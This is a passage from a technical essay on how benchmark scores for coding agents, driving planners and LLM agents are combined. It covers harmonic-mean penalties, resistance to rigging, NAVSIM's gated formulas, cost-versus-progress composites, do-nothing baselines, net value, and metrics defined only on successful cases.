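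Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, wanted to give partial credit and to leave room for agents that outperform experts. For each of their 498 tasks they divide the agent's speedup by the expert's. An agent that makes a program 1.2 times faster where the expert made it 5 times faster gets a ratio of 0.24. They then take the harmonic mean over all N tasks, with a floor of 0.001:

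score = N / Σ [1 / max(ratio, 0.001)]

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum in the denominator. A ratio of 0.5 adds 2, 0.01 adds 100, and the floor adds 1,000. Beating the expert by any margin lowers the sum by less than 1 compared with matching the expert. An agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks and is at the floor on the last one scores 498/1,497, or 0.33. It would rank below an agent that reached only 34% of the expert's speedup on every task.

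Ma and colleagues added the floor to stop near-zero ratios from dominating, but 0.001 is too low to do that. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated each task's share of the sum for eight submissions that appear on both leaderboards. Each submission's ten worst tasks, out of 498, made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum. For the submission that used Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 made up 33.6%. Without that task, the submission's score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

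Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a benchmark to penalise severe slowdowns, but a failed patch can also produce a ratio near zero. SWE-fficiency treats a failed patch as leaving the program's speed unchanged, so its ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. Failing a task on which the expert doubled the speed adds 2 to the sum. Failing one on which the expert achieved a speedup of 1,000 or more adds 1,000, and the largest expert speedup was about 249,000. The penalty for a failure therefore depends mostly on the expert's speedup.

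To test the effect of this penalty, Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2.

| Submission | Rank on GSO | Rank on SWE-fficiency | Rank on SWE-fficiency with capped penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
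| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions, a Kendall's tau of 0.36. Capping the penalty on SWE-fficiency reverses the order of 8 of the 28 pairs and changes the rank of six of the eight submissions. The capped ranking disagrees with GSO's on only three pairs, all among Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5. The tasks also contribute to the disagreement. When Chen and colleagues scored both benchmarks by the share of tasks on which an agent matched the expert, the rankings still disagreed on six pairs, and when they used harmonic scoring on both, the rankings disagreed on 11.

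They offer the cap as a diagnostic and don't recommend 0.5 as the right floor. The cap's obvious drawback is that a patch that breaks the program gets at least as much credit as a working one with half the expert's speedup.

Ma and colleagues report that scores vary by less than 0.5% between measurement runs, and conclude that differences in rank reflect real differences in capability. But each agent attempted each task only once. A different result on a second attempt at one high-leverage task could change the score by far more than 0.5%.

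### How many results must change to alter the winner

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares other rules by calculating, for every model, the smallest number of task results someone would have to change to put that model first. The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of voting rules, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. The paper assumes that a developer changes the results by secretly training the model on some of the benchmark's tasks, which raises its score on those tasks to 100% and changes nothing else.

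They did this for 22 models on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. They included three of the rules above and pairwise majority, under which the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks. The table gives the median over all models.

| Rule | MMLU subjects to change | BIG-Bench Hard tasks to change |
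|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median | 23 of 57 (40%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 (51%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

With an arithmetic mean, the developer starts with the tasks on which the model has the most to gain and stops once the total gain covers the gap to the leader. A few jumps from 30% to 100% can be enough. With mean win rate, a jump like that raises the model's score only according to how many other models it overtakes. If the leader beats nearly everyone on nearly every task, a challenger has to do the same. With the median or pairwise majority, the developer needs to change the results on about half the tasks at most, because the remaining results then no longer matter.

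These medians describe a typical model, which starts well below the leader. For models near the top, mean win rate has a smaller advantage. On MMLU, changing five subjects or fewer was enough for 14% of models with the arithmetic mean, 9% with the median, and 5% with each of the other two rules. The difference between 14% and 5% is only two models out of 22. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share was lowest for pairwise majority, at 0.33%, compared with 0.49% for mean win rate and about 1% for the mean and median. Assuming perfect scores after training also favors the developer, since leaked test data may help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks.

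Resistance to rigging is only one consideration. The evaluation suite HELM originally used mean win rate because its tests had metrics on different scales. Its 2025 Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison and can shift with small differences in score. Under pairwise majority, the result between any two models doesn't depend on which others are included, but the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that there is no ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found a clear winner in both of their collections.

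### Gates and weights in NAVSIM

NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving policies, combines gates with a weighted mean. A policy, which in this field is usually called a planner, receives a recorded traffic scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator drives the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Version 1 computes the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score for each scene:

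PDM score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision gate is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. The road gate is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Progress runs from 0 to 1. The last two components are pass-or-fail tests, one for keeping a safe time margin from a collision and one for comfort, meaning smooth motion. Within a scene, 0.4 more progress makes up for failing the comfort test, but nothing makes up for leaving the drivable area.

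The gates prevent progress from making up for a crash within a scene, but the benchmark takes a plain average across scenes, so in the overall ranking, progress in other scenes can make up for the crash. A planner that gains a little over two percentage points of progress in every scene raises its score by about as much as crashing in one more scene out of 100 would lower it.

Because of the order of these steps, readers can't reconstruct the score from published averages, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) lists a baseline that receives no camera images, only the car's own motion and the driving command. Putting its component averages into the formula gives 55.8, but its actual score is 65.6. A planner that leaves the road also gets zero progress for that scene, so multiplying the averages counts the same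 failure twice.

Their table also shows which components still separate planners. The ranges below cover 24 entries, including four versions of their own planner, DrivoR. The ranges exclude the human driver, the baseline without cameras and PDM-Closed, a planner that is given the true state of the scene. The last column estimates how many points the range among the leaders changes the score.

| Component (%) | All 24 entries | The 11 entries scoring above 90 | Effect among those 11 |
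|---|---|---|---|
| Collision gate | 96.9–99.5 | 97.9–99.5 | 1.5 |
| Road gate | 90.7–99.2 | 97.3–99.2 | 1.8 |
| Progress | 76.8–91.6 | 83.3–91.6 | 3.5 |
| Time-to-collision | 91.7–98.0 | 94.9–98.0 | 1.3 |
| Comfort | 95.6–100 | 99.3–100 | 0.1 |

Progress separates the leaders most. The road gate matters a lot across the whole table but less among the best planners, which now nearly always stay on the road. Comfort has almost no influence, and 19 of the 24 entries score exactly 100 on it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that planners failed the comfort test in only 0.14% of evaluations. Planners can still fail it, since PDM-Closed scored 86.9.

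The weight on progress can give a system a higher score despite worse safety results. Centaur beats DriveSuprim on both gates and on time-to-collision, but DriveSuprim has the higher PDM score, 93.5 to 92.6, because it leads on progress, 91.3 to 85.9.

Version 1 also gave no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical on the scored components, except that one path in each pair went against the direction of its lane. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the mean difference in PDM score between the two paths in a pair was 0.00002.

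### What version 2 changed

Version 2 added driving direction and traffic lights as gates. It also replaced the comfort test with three components: lane keeping, history comfort (whether the plan continues the car's past motion smoothly) and extended comfort (whether successive plans agree with each other). *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the formula for the extended score:

extended score = collision × road × direction × lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

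According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the direction gate is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres in an oncoming lane within a one-second window, 0.5 from 2 to 6 metres, and 0 beyond that. Version 2 also has a filter that sets the planner's component to 1 if the human driver in the recording failed the same test, perhaps to get around a parked van. The benchmark's official two-stage form adds a second set of synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a shifted or rotated position.

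Extended comfort needs two successive plans, so it's undefined when one is missing. *CodeWAM* gives the formula with a divisor of 16 only for cases where extended comfort is available. In other cases, dropping the term and dividing by the remaining weights, which add up to 14, would raise the share of progress in the weighted mean from 31% to 36%. Counting the term as zero would limit the score to 0.875. The human filter can't supply the missing value, because it never applies to extended comfort, as the Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* specifies for its own version of the score. In a results table in *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the planner ARTEMIS has no value for extended comfort but has a total of 83.1, the same as one version of DriveSuprim. The table doesn't show whether the two totals include the same terms.

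The new comfort components differ in how well they separate planners. History comfort is 98.2 or 98.3 for all seven planners that Li and colleagues compare with their own, so it barely separates them, like the old test. Extended comfort ranges from 70.9 to 87.2, and the two planners with the lowest totals have the two highest values, so this component narrows the gaps between the totals.

Rescoring the same driving under version 2 can reverse the ranking of two planners. In Zhu and colleagues' results, a ReCogDrive planner trained by reinforcement learning beats GTRS-Dense on the PDM score, 0.905 to 0.893, but loses on the extended score, 0.854 to 0.876. It follows the correct lane direction less consistently and is clearly worse at lane keeping (0.802 to 0.875), which version 1 didn't count.

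### Whether the score predicts closed-loop driving

NAVSIM version 1 tests a single plan per scene. In closed-loop driving, the car acts on its plan, observes the result and plans again, so small errors can build up. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 simulated routes. NAVSIM's PDM score and the Bench2Drive score had a rank correlation of 0.90 and put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, correlated at −0.36 with closed-loop results in a separate set of seven planners.

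Progress had the highest correlation with the closed-loop score (0.83), followed by the road gate (0.71), time-to-collision (0.59) and the collision gate (0.45). Multiplying only the two gates and progress gave a score that correlated with the closed-loop score as well as the full formula did. These differences are uncertain because the comparison covers only eight planners and Bench2Drive scores can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner.

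The largest disagreement concerns SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises when the car is too slow. NAVSIM's progress scores give little support for that explanation, because SafeDrive made more progress there than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtook it. It also beat both on the gates and on time-to-collision. In the third reversed pair, DriveSuprim beats SparseDriveV2 on all four of these components but loses in closed-loop driving. Every planner scored at least 99.9 on comfort. No sensible change to the weights or the combining rule could therefore correct any of the three reversed pairs. Correcting them would require a component that measures something NAVSIM version 1 leaves out.

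For version 2, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the two-stage score correlates strongly with closed-loop results in another simulator, nuPlan, particularly for planners that learn from data.

A correlation between score and driving quality across planners doesn't guarantee that training one planner to score higher will make it drive better. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 288 difficult closed-loop scenes, comparing planners before and after optimisation for a driving score. They ran each planner once with a simulated controller steering the car along the plan and once with the car following the plan exactly. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller ReCogDrive model's PDM score from 0.580 to 0.798 when the controller steered, but lowered it from 0.688 to 0.452 when the car followed the plan exactly. The larger ReCogDrive model and Qwen-Drive showed the same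 pattern, while NoRD and TOAD improved in both conditions.

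## Scoring cost against task progress

NAVSIM's components all describe how well a car drives. When a weighted sum includes cost as a component, the weights also determine how much money a given amount of progress is worth. A designer can choose the weights without calculating that amount, which may be far from what a user would pay.

### The price set by the weights

In the invented comparison, the first designer gives progress a weight of 0.6 and cost efficiency a weight of 0.2, so saving $1 of the $10 budget raises the composite score as much as about 3.3 percentage points of progress. The second designer swaps the two weights, so saving $1 adds 0.06 to the score and a percentage point of progress adds only 0.002, which makes $1 worth 30 points of progress.

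The same arithmetic gives the value that the formula places on a whole finished task:

implied value = (weight on progress / weight on cost efficiency) × budget

A finished task is worth $30 under the first designer's weights and $3.33 under the second's. These dollar figures are easier to judge than the weights. Someone who would otherwise pay a contractor $50 per task can see that both are too low. If the budget were $20 instead of $10, the same weights would make a finished task worth $60 and $6.67, respectively.

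### A policy that does nothing

Suppose a fourth policy, Idle, stops as soon as it receives a task. It makes no progress and spends nothing, so its cost efficiency is a perfect 1. It also makes no errors, so its recovery rate is undefined and the designer has to choose what value to enter.

| Policy | Score with weights 0.6/0.2/0.2 | Score with weights 0.2/0.6/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.732 | 0.532 |
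| Balanced | 0.704 | 0.684 |
| Frugal | 0.616 | 0.816 |
| Idle, recovery set to 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Idle, recovery set to 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Under the second set of weights, Idle beats both Thorough and Balanced if its recovery rate counts as 1. It still beats Thorough if the rate counts as 0.

The choice of recovery rate explains part of this, and the price explains the rest. At $3.33 per finished task, Thorough's 80% is worth $2.67 but costs $7. A user who valued tasks that little would do better to run nothing. If the designer finds Idle's position absurd, the weights don't match what the designer thinks a task is worth, so adding a do-nothing policy to the table is a simple way to check the weights.

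On some benchmarks, doing nothing also earns credit for progress. Tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, tests customer-service agents by checking whether the database ends up in the right state and, on some tasks, whether the reply contains required text. When a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for retail, 5 of 115 tasks (about 4%). If a composite also rewarded low cost, such an agent would get full marks for cost in addition to its credit for progress.

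### Ratios, budgets and targets

Progress per dollar uses no weights. Frugal gets 0.40, Balanced 0.16 and Thorough 0.11. But a policy that completed 1% of the work for half a cent would get 2.00 and beat all three, because the ratio doesn't measure how much work gets done. The ratio is undefined for Idle, which makes no progress and spends nothing.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a related ratio, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. This is the expected cost of one correct answer if attempts are independent and someone can tell when an answer is right. Under those conditions, a cheap, unreliable model can be a good buy. The ratio misleads when computed from averages over many tasks. If Frugal fully completes 40% of tasks at $1 per attempt, it costs $2.50 per completed task on average. But if it always completes the same 40%, retrying will never complete the others.

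Another option is to give every system the same budget and compare scores, but the ranking then depends on the budget. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models with output limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS was first with 92.3%, 12 points ahead of the next model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest model came first at 512 tokens and LLaMA-3.3 70B came first at 1,024.

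Part of this reflects the length of the models' answers. Answers that hit the token limit counted as wrong, and Qwen-3 32B still hit it on 59.7% of GPQA questions at 4,096 tokens. These scores are relevant to a user with the same limit but are little guide to a model's ability without one. METR, which evaluates AI agents, reviewed measures of this kind in 2026. It recommends telling agents their budget and the scoring rule, because people approach a problem differently when they expect to work on it for a day rather than a week.

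Comparing costs at a fixed score has the opposite problem. If the target is 60% progress, Balanced reaches it for $4 and Thorough for $7, while Frugal has no result. Lowering the target to 40% makes Frugal the winner, and raising it to 75% leaves only Thorough. Progress beyond the target also doesn't count. METR describes this measure as common in studies of how fast AI prices are falling, where researchers want to follow a fixed level of performance.

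### Cost-performance frontiers

An evaluator can plot cost against performance instead of reporting a single number, and mark the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system dominates. The argument for controlling for cost when evaluating agents goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). When an agent can test its own answers, more attempts keep raising its accuracy. The paper cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and to over 30% with a million. A ranking on accuracy alone can therefore favor agents that spend more over agents that are better designed.

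Kapoor and colleagues compared three published coding agents with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple method called a model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than this method, and one of the three, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. The researchers note that the result may not carry over to harder tasks.

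The same group later built a leaderboard that reports both quantities. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The most expensive model tested was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average less than a third of the models were on the frontier per benchmark. A higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

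Agents with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* page lists two agents that scored 9.2% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. One cost $111.11 and the other $1.74. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an agent with GPT-5 scored 42.3% for $171, while one with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577. These models date from 2025, and the team has paused adding new ones, so the page is no longer much help in choosing a current model.

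Kapoor and colleagues draw the leaderboard's frontier as a convex hull, with straight lines between its points, because a user can mix two agents by sending some tasks to each. Sending half the tasks to Thorough and half to Frugal would give 60% progress for an average of $4. Balanced gives 65% for the same money, so it stays on the hull. If Balanced gave only 58%, the mixture would dominate it, even though no other single policy would.

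The comparison of cost and accuracy also includes a point with zero accuracy and zero cost, since a user can always choose not to deploy an agent. On tau-bench's airline tasks, the zero-cost point should be at 38% accuracy, because an agent that does nothing scores 38%. The best agents on the leaderboard scored 56%, which is 18 points higher.

A frontier rules out poor choices but doesn't show which of the rest is best. All three invented policies are on it, and so is Idle, because no policy can cost less. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object to frontiers because they can't help someone decide between a cheap model that makes mistakes and an expensive one that makes fewer. To make that decision, the user needs to put a price on mistakes.

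### Net value

If a finished task is worth V dollars to the user and partial work has proportional value, then

net value = V × progress − cost

Balanced's completion rate is 25 percentage points higher than Frugal's, and it costs $3 more. The extra cost is worthwhile if 0.25 × V exceeds $3, which means V must exceed $12. Thorough adds another 15 points for another $3, which is worthwhile if V exceeds $20. Frugal is therefore best when V is between $2.50 and $12, Balanced between $12 and $20, and Thorough above $20. Below $2.50, all three lose money and Idle is best.

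| Value of a finished task | Thorough | Balanced | Frugal | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | −$5.40 | −$2.70 | −$0.20 | $0 |
| $10 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $3.00 | $0 |
| $15 | $5.00 | $5.75 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $30 | $17.00 | $15.50 | $11.00 | $0 |

If recovery is left out, a weighted sum of progress and cost efficiency always ranks policies in the same order as net value at the price the weights imply. The first designer's weights correspond to the $30 row. Net value still depends on a judgement, but expresses it as an amount of money that the user may already know or can estimate. If a person would otherwise do the whole task for $20, and would finish whatever the agent leaves undone at the same rate, then V is $20. A user who is unsure of V can compute a table like this one and check whether the same policy ranks first at every plausible value.

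Proportional value is a strong assumption. Half of a database migration may have no value, or negative value if someone has to undo it. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, for example because nobody has to check the work any more. In such cases, V should multiply the probability of an acceptable result rather than the average share of steps completed.

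Failures also differ in how much harm they do. On web tasks, an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. Zellinger and Thomson's version of net value therefore sets separate prices for errors, delays and declining to answer, and subtracts them along with the cost of running the model. If only errors are priced, it ranks systems the same way as the formula above, with the price of an error in place of V.

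They estimate that price for medical diagnosis by multiplying the assumed cost of a malpractice suit, $500,000, by the probability that a diagnostic error leads to one, which they put at about 1 in 1,500. The result is $333 per error. This covers only what the provider pays in lawsuits and leaves out the harm to patients, so a public health service would need a much higher figure.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that users who automate meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost more than model calls. In their experiment on difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. Agent runs can cost dollars rather than fractions of a cent, so the threshold for agents is probably higher. The most expensive system also isn't necessarily the most powerful, as the leaderboard's web browsing results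 show.

### Whether the extra progress is real

Net value treats each policy's progress as known, but benchmarks only estimate it. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs to recompute the frontiers on seven benchmarks. Each step along a frontier goes from one run to a more expensive and more accurate one. They compared the two runs in each step task by task, correcting for the number of comparisons. For 27 of the 35 steps, they couldn't rule out that the two runs were equally accurate.

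The main reason is that the benchmarks are small. If two runs disagree on m tasks and the same run wins all of them, the probability of a split at least that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m, which falls below 5% only when m is at least six. On a benchmark with 48 tasks, six tasks are 12.5 percentage points, so no smaller gap can be significant. The only benchmark on which every step passed the test was USACO, a set of 307 programming contest problems.

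The more expensive agent can still be the better choice when its lead in accuracy isn't statistically significant. On 48 tasks from SWE-bench, the most accurate run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a gap that wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The leader's extra solutions cost about $19.50 each. A team that values a repaired bug at $200 would still do better to choose the leader, since seven extra repairs is the best available estimate, even though the true number could be much smaller. For a team that values a repair at $25, the choice is close enough to justify testing both agents on more tasks first. Srinivasan and Menzies describe the cheaper run as a candidate for further evaluation, not as an equal.

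### A composite for command-line agents

Chi, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Matters*, built a composite that rewards low cost only when an agent achieves something. They combined seven models with four command-line interfaces, the programs through which a model runs commands and edits files, and tested the 28 combinations on 30 tasks. Within each of three difficulty levels, the score is

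score = (0.6 × quality + 0.4 × quality within budget) × (1 − expensive failure rate)

Quality is the average reward, from 0 to 1. Quality within budget counts a task's reward only if the task's cost fits the budget, and averages the results over five budgets so the score doesn't depend on a single limit. The expensive failure rate is the share of tasks on which the agent earned nothing and spent more than a set threshold. An agent that earns no reward scores 0 however little it spends, which prevents the problem with Idle.

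The leading system depended on the measure. GLM-5.1 with Qwen Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash with Codex CLI completed the most tasks, 18 each. Qwen3.6-Plus with Codex CLI was cheapest per completed task, at $0.074, and the same model with Kimi Code CLI had the highest composite score.

To test the ranking, Chi and colleagues changed the weight on quality from 0.6 to values between 0.4 and 0.8. Between 12 and 20 of the 28 places changed, but the winner stayed the same. Removing the budget term changed the winner and moved one combination by 13 places.

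These checks do not vary the budgets themselves. Chi and colleagues set the budgets from the costs of earlier runs that earned some reward, and even for the hardest tasks they range from only $0.11 to $1.46. A user who values a task at $20 would not care much about differences of that size.

Among the 16 combinations with results on the full set of 80 tasks, the composite's winner was again Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi Code CLI, which completed 41 tasks for about $5.66 in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same interface came third on the composite but completed 50 tasks for about $33.85, an extra cost of about $3.13 for each additional task. If only completed tasks count, the composite's winner has the highest net value of the 16 when a task is worth between about $0.47 and $3.13, and DeepSeek has the highest above that. Each combination attempted each task only once, so some of the nine-task difference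 may be luck. Still, the winner's stability under different weights is little evidence that it is the best choice for users who put a higher value on their tasks.

### What counts as cost

Most agent benchmarks measure cost as what the provider charges for tokens. This is hard to calculate correctly because input, output and cached tokens have different prices. Agents send their growing history back to the model at every step, and providers charge less for the part they have cached. Even with that discount, cached text made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost in one study covered by the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026). Srinivasan and Menzies found two runs whose logged costs were roughly ten times too high, apparently because cached tokens were counted twice. They recalculated the cost of one run as $180.13, compared with the $1,789.67 in the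 log.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. On SWE-bench, the tasks that agents rarely solved cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for those of middling difficulty. An evaluator who tests only middling tasks, because they separate agents best, underestimates the cost of the full set by about 20%. (Measuring cost only on successful runs would similarly leave out many of the most expensive attempts.)

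The relative cost of two systems also depends on how people use them. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al.) discusses NovelQA, a benchmark that asks all its questions about a novel at once. On NovelQA, retrieving only the relevant passages costs half as much as giving the model the whole book. When a reader asks one question at a time, the model has to process the whole book again for each question, so retrieval costs less than a twentieth as much.

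Arena, which ranks models using sessions with real users, had a related problem with cost per task. Later tasks in a session cost more because the model has more history to process, so models that people kept using looked expensive. Arena now counts at most the first three tasks of each session. That makes the comparison fairer, but people who work in long sessions will pay more per task than the listed cost.

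The time a model takes can matter more than the tokens it uses. In Zellinger and Thomson's experiment, when waiting was free, reasoning models came out ahead once a mistake cost one cent. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $10 a minute.

Srinivasan and Menzies leave human review, hosting and external tools out of their costs, while METR says that cost should ideally include everything. Leaving out review can change which policy is best, even if review costs the same for every policy. Suppose checking each result in the invented example takes $5 worth of someone's time. The cost differences between the three policies don't change, so the switches stay at $12 and $20. But Frugal now costs $6 per task and breaks even only at $15, where Balanced is already better. Doing nothing is best up to about $13.85, and Balanced is best from there to $20, so Frugal is never the best choice. Balanced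 also now makes the most progress per dollar.

### When prices change

A price cut can reverse a ranking without any new runs. OpenAI reduced the price of its o3 model from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Srinivasan and Menzies found 16 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard whose costs were still calculated at the old prices, which were five times the new ones.

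If Thorough's model got the same 80% price cut, its cost would fall from $7 to $1.40 per task. It would then be cheaper and better than Balanced. Under the second designer's weights, its score would rise from 0.532 to 0.868, moving it from last place to first.

Because prices change, researchers testing whether a new method works may prefer a fixed measure, such as tokens or computing power. Buyers need to know the cost in dollars, and the two kinds of measure can favor different systems. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the leaderboard's frontier for accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier for accuracy and dollars in only one. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts next to the dollar figures, so anyone can recalculate the costs at current prices. For agents that reuse a lot of stored text, the counts would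 have to list cached tokens separately.

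## Using metrics that are defined on only some cases

Every run has a cost and an amount of progress, even if both are zero, but a policy can only recover in runs where it made an error. This makes the recovery rate a conditional metric, meaning it is computed only on cases that meet a condition. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the condition. If Thorough makes an error in 20% of its runs, Balanced in 40% and Frugal in 60%, those percentages are the recovery rate's coverage for each policy.

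| Policy | Runs with an error (coverage) | Recovery rate among those runs | Runs with an unrecovered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 20% | 96% | 0.8% |
| Balanced | 40% | 97% | 1.2% |
| Frugal | 60% | 98% | 1.2% |

Thorough has the lowest recovery rate but the fewest unrecovered errors, because it makes fewer errors overall. Most users would care more about the last column, which covers every run.

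### How conditional metrics mislead

Each policy's behaviour determines which cases count towards its score, so two policies are scored on different cases. If Thorough avoids simple mistakes, its remaining errors will tend to come at the hardest steps, where recovery is also hardest. Its recovery rate could then fall as it learns to avoid more simple mistakes.

The number of cases can also be very small. A policy that recovers from five errors out of five has a perfect score, but a policy with a true recovery rate of 55% would also recover from all five about one time in 20. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks and measured what share of an agent's tool calls produced new evidence or prepared for a call that did. It averages this "effective interaction rate" over successful runs only. On the 43 harder tasks, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's rate of 33.0%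 is therefore based on the three tasks it solved, while GPT-6 Astra's rate of 52.4% is based on 28.

Finally, a system can score near the maximum on such a metric by meeting its condition only in cases where it is easy to do well. For example, an agent that gives up whenever a task looks difficult can have excellent averages over the tasks it completes successfully.

Suppose two agents attempt a benchmark of 100 tasks, with 50 easy tasks, 40 hard ones, and 10 that neither agent solves. Agent A solves the easy tasks in 10 steps each and the hard ones in 30 steps each. Agent B solves only the easy tasks, in 12 steps each.

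| Agent | Tasks solved | Average steps per solved task | Average steps on the 50 tasks both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | (50 × 10 + 40 × 30) / 90 = 18.9 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 12 | 12 |

B looks more efficient, although A is faster on every task that both solved. If A stopped attempting the hard tasks, its average would improve from 18.9 to 10. Adding the success rate to the composite as a separate component would penalise B for the tasks it missed, but B would still get credit for an efficiency lead it doesn't have.

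### Comparing systems on the tasks they all solved

One remedy is to compare efficiency only on tasks that all the compared systems solved, as in the last column of the table. This can reverse the result, as it does with Liu and colleagues' data. MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved 135 tasks and MiMo-V2.6-Flash solved 106. Over all runs, including failures, Pro made more tool calls per task than Flash (about 44.6 versus 41.7). On the 102 tasks that both models solved, Pro made fewer (28.5 versus 33.1).

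The comparison discards 33 of Pro's successes but only four of Flash's, so it leaves out most of what Pro can do and Flash can't. It also overrepresents easy tasks, because the two systems are less likely to both succeed on hard ones. Liu and colleagues compare six pairs this way, which leaves between 95 and 158 of the 191 tasks for each pair.

The common set shrinks further as the comparison includes more systems. All 27 models can have at most 74 tasks in common, because Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro solved only 74. Comparing models in pairs keeps more tasks, but each pair has its own set, so the results can form a cycle, as they can under pairwise majority.

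A common-success comparison is therefore a good way to check a claim that one system is more efficient than another. It is less suitable as a component of a composite score, because adding or removing a system can change the set of tasks used to compute every system's score.

### Giving every case a score

The alternative is to define efficiency for failures too. Success weighted by path length, a measure from robot navigation, does this by giving failures zero:

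score = (1/N) × Σ [Sᵢ × Lᵢ / max(Pᵢ, Lᵢ)]

N is the number of tasks, Sᵢ is 1 if the system solved task i and 0 if it didn't, Lᵢ is a reference length for task i, and Pᵢ is the length the system needed. If the reference is 10 steps for the easy tasks and 30 for the hard ones, A scores 0.90. B scores 0.42, because it gets 10/12 of the credit on half the tasks and none on the other half.

This score equals the success rate multiplied by the average efficiency among successes, so a composite that also includes the success rate counts success twice. Another option is to count each unsolved task as having used the full step limit. With a limit of 50, A averages 22 steps per task and B averages 31, though the size of the gap depends on the limit.

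*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the navigation measure for assistants that book rides for users. The reference for each task is the median effort of people who did the assistant's job. A successful conversation starts with a score of 1, which is multiplied by 0.884 for each tool call beyond the reference and by 0.783 for each extra message to the user. Three extra messages reduce the score to 0.48. The researchers estimated the two penalties by asking people which of two successful conversations was more efficient.

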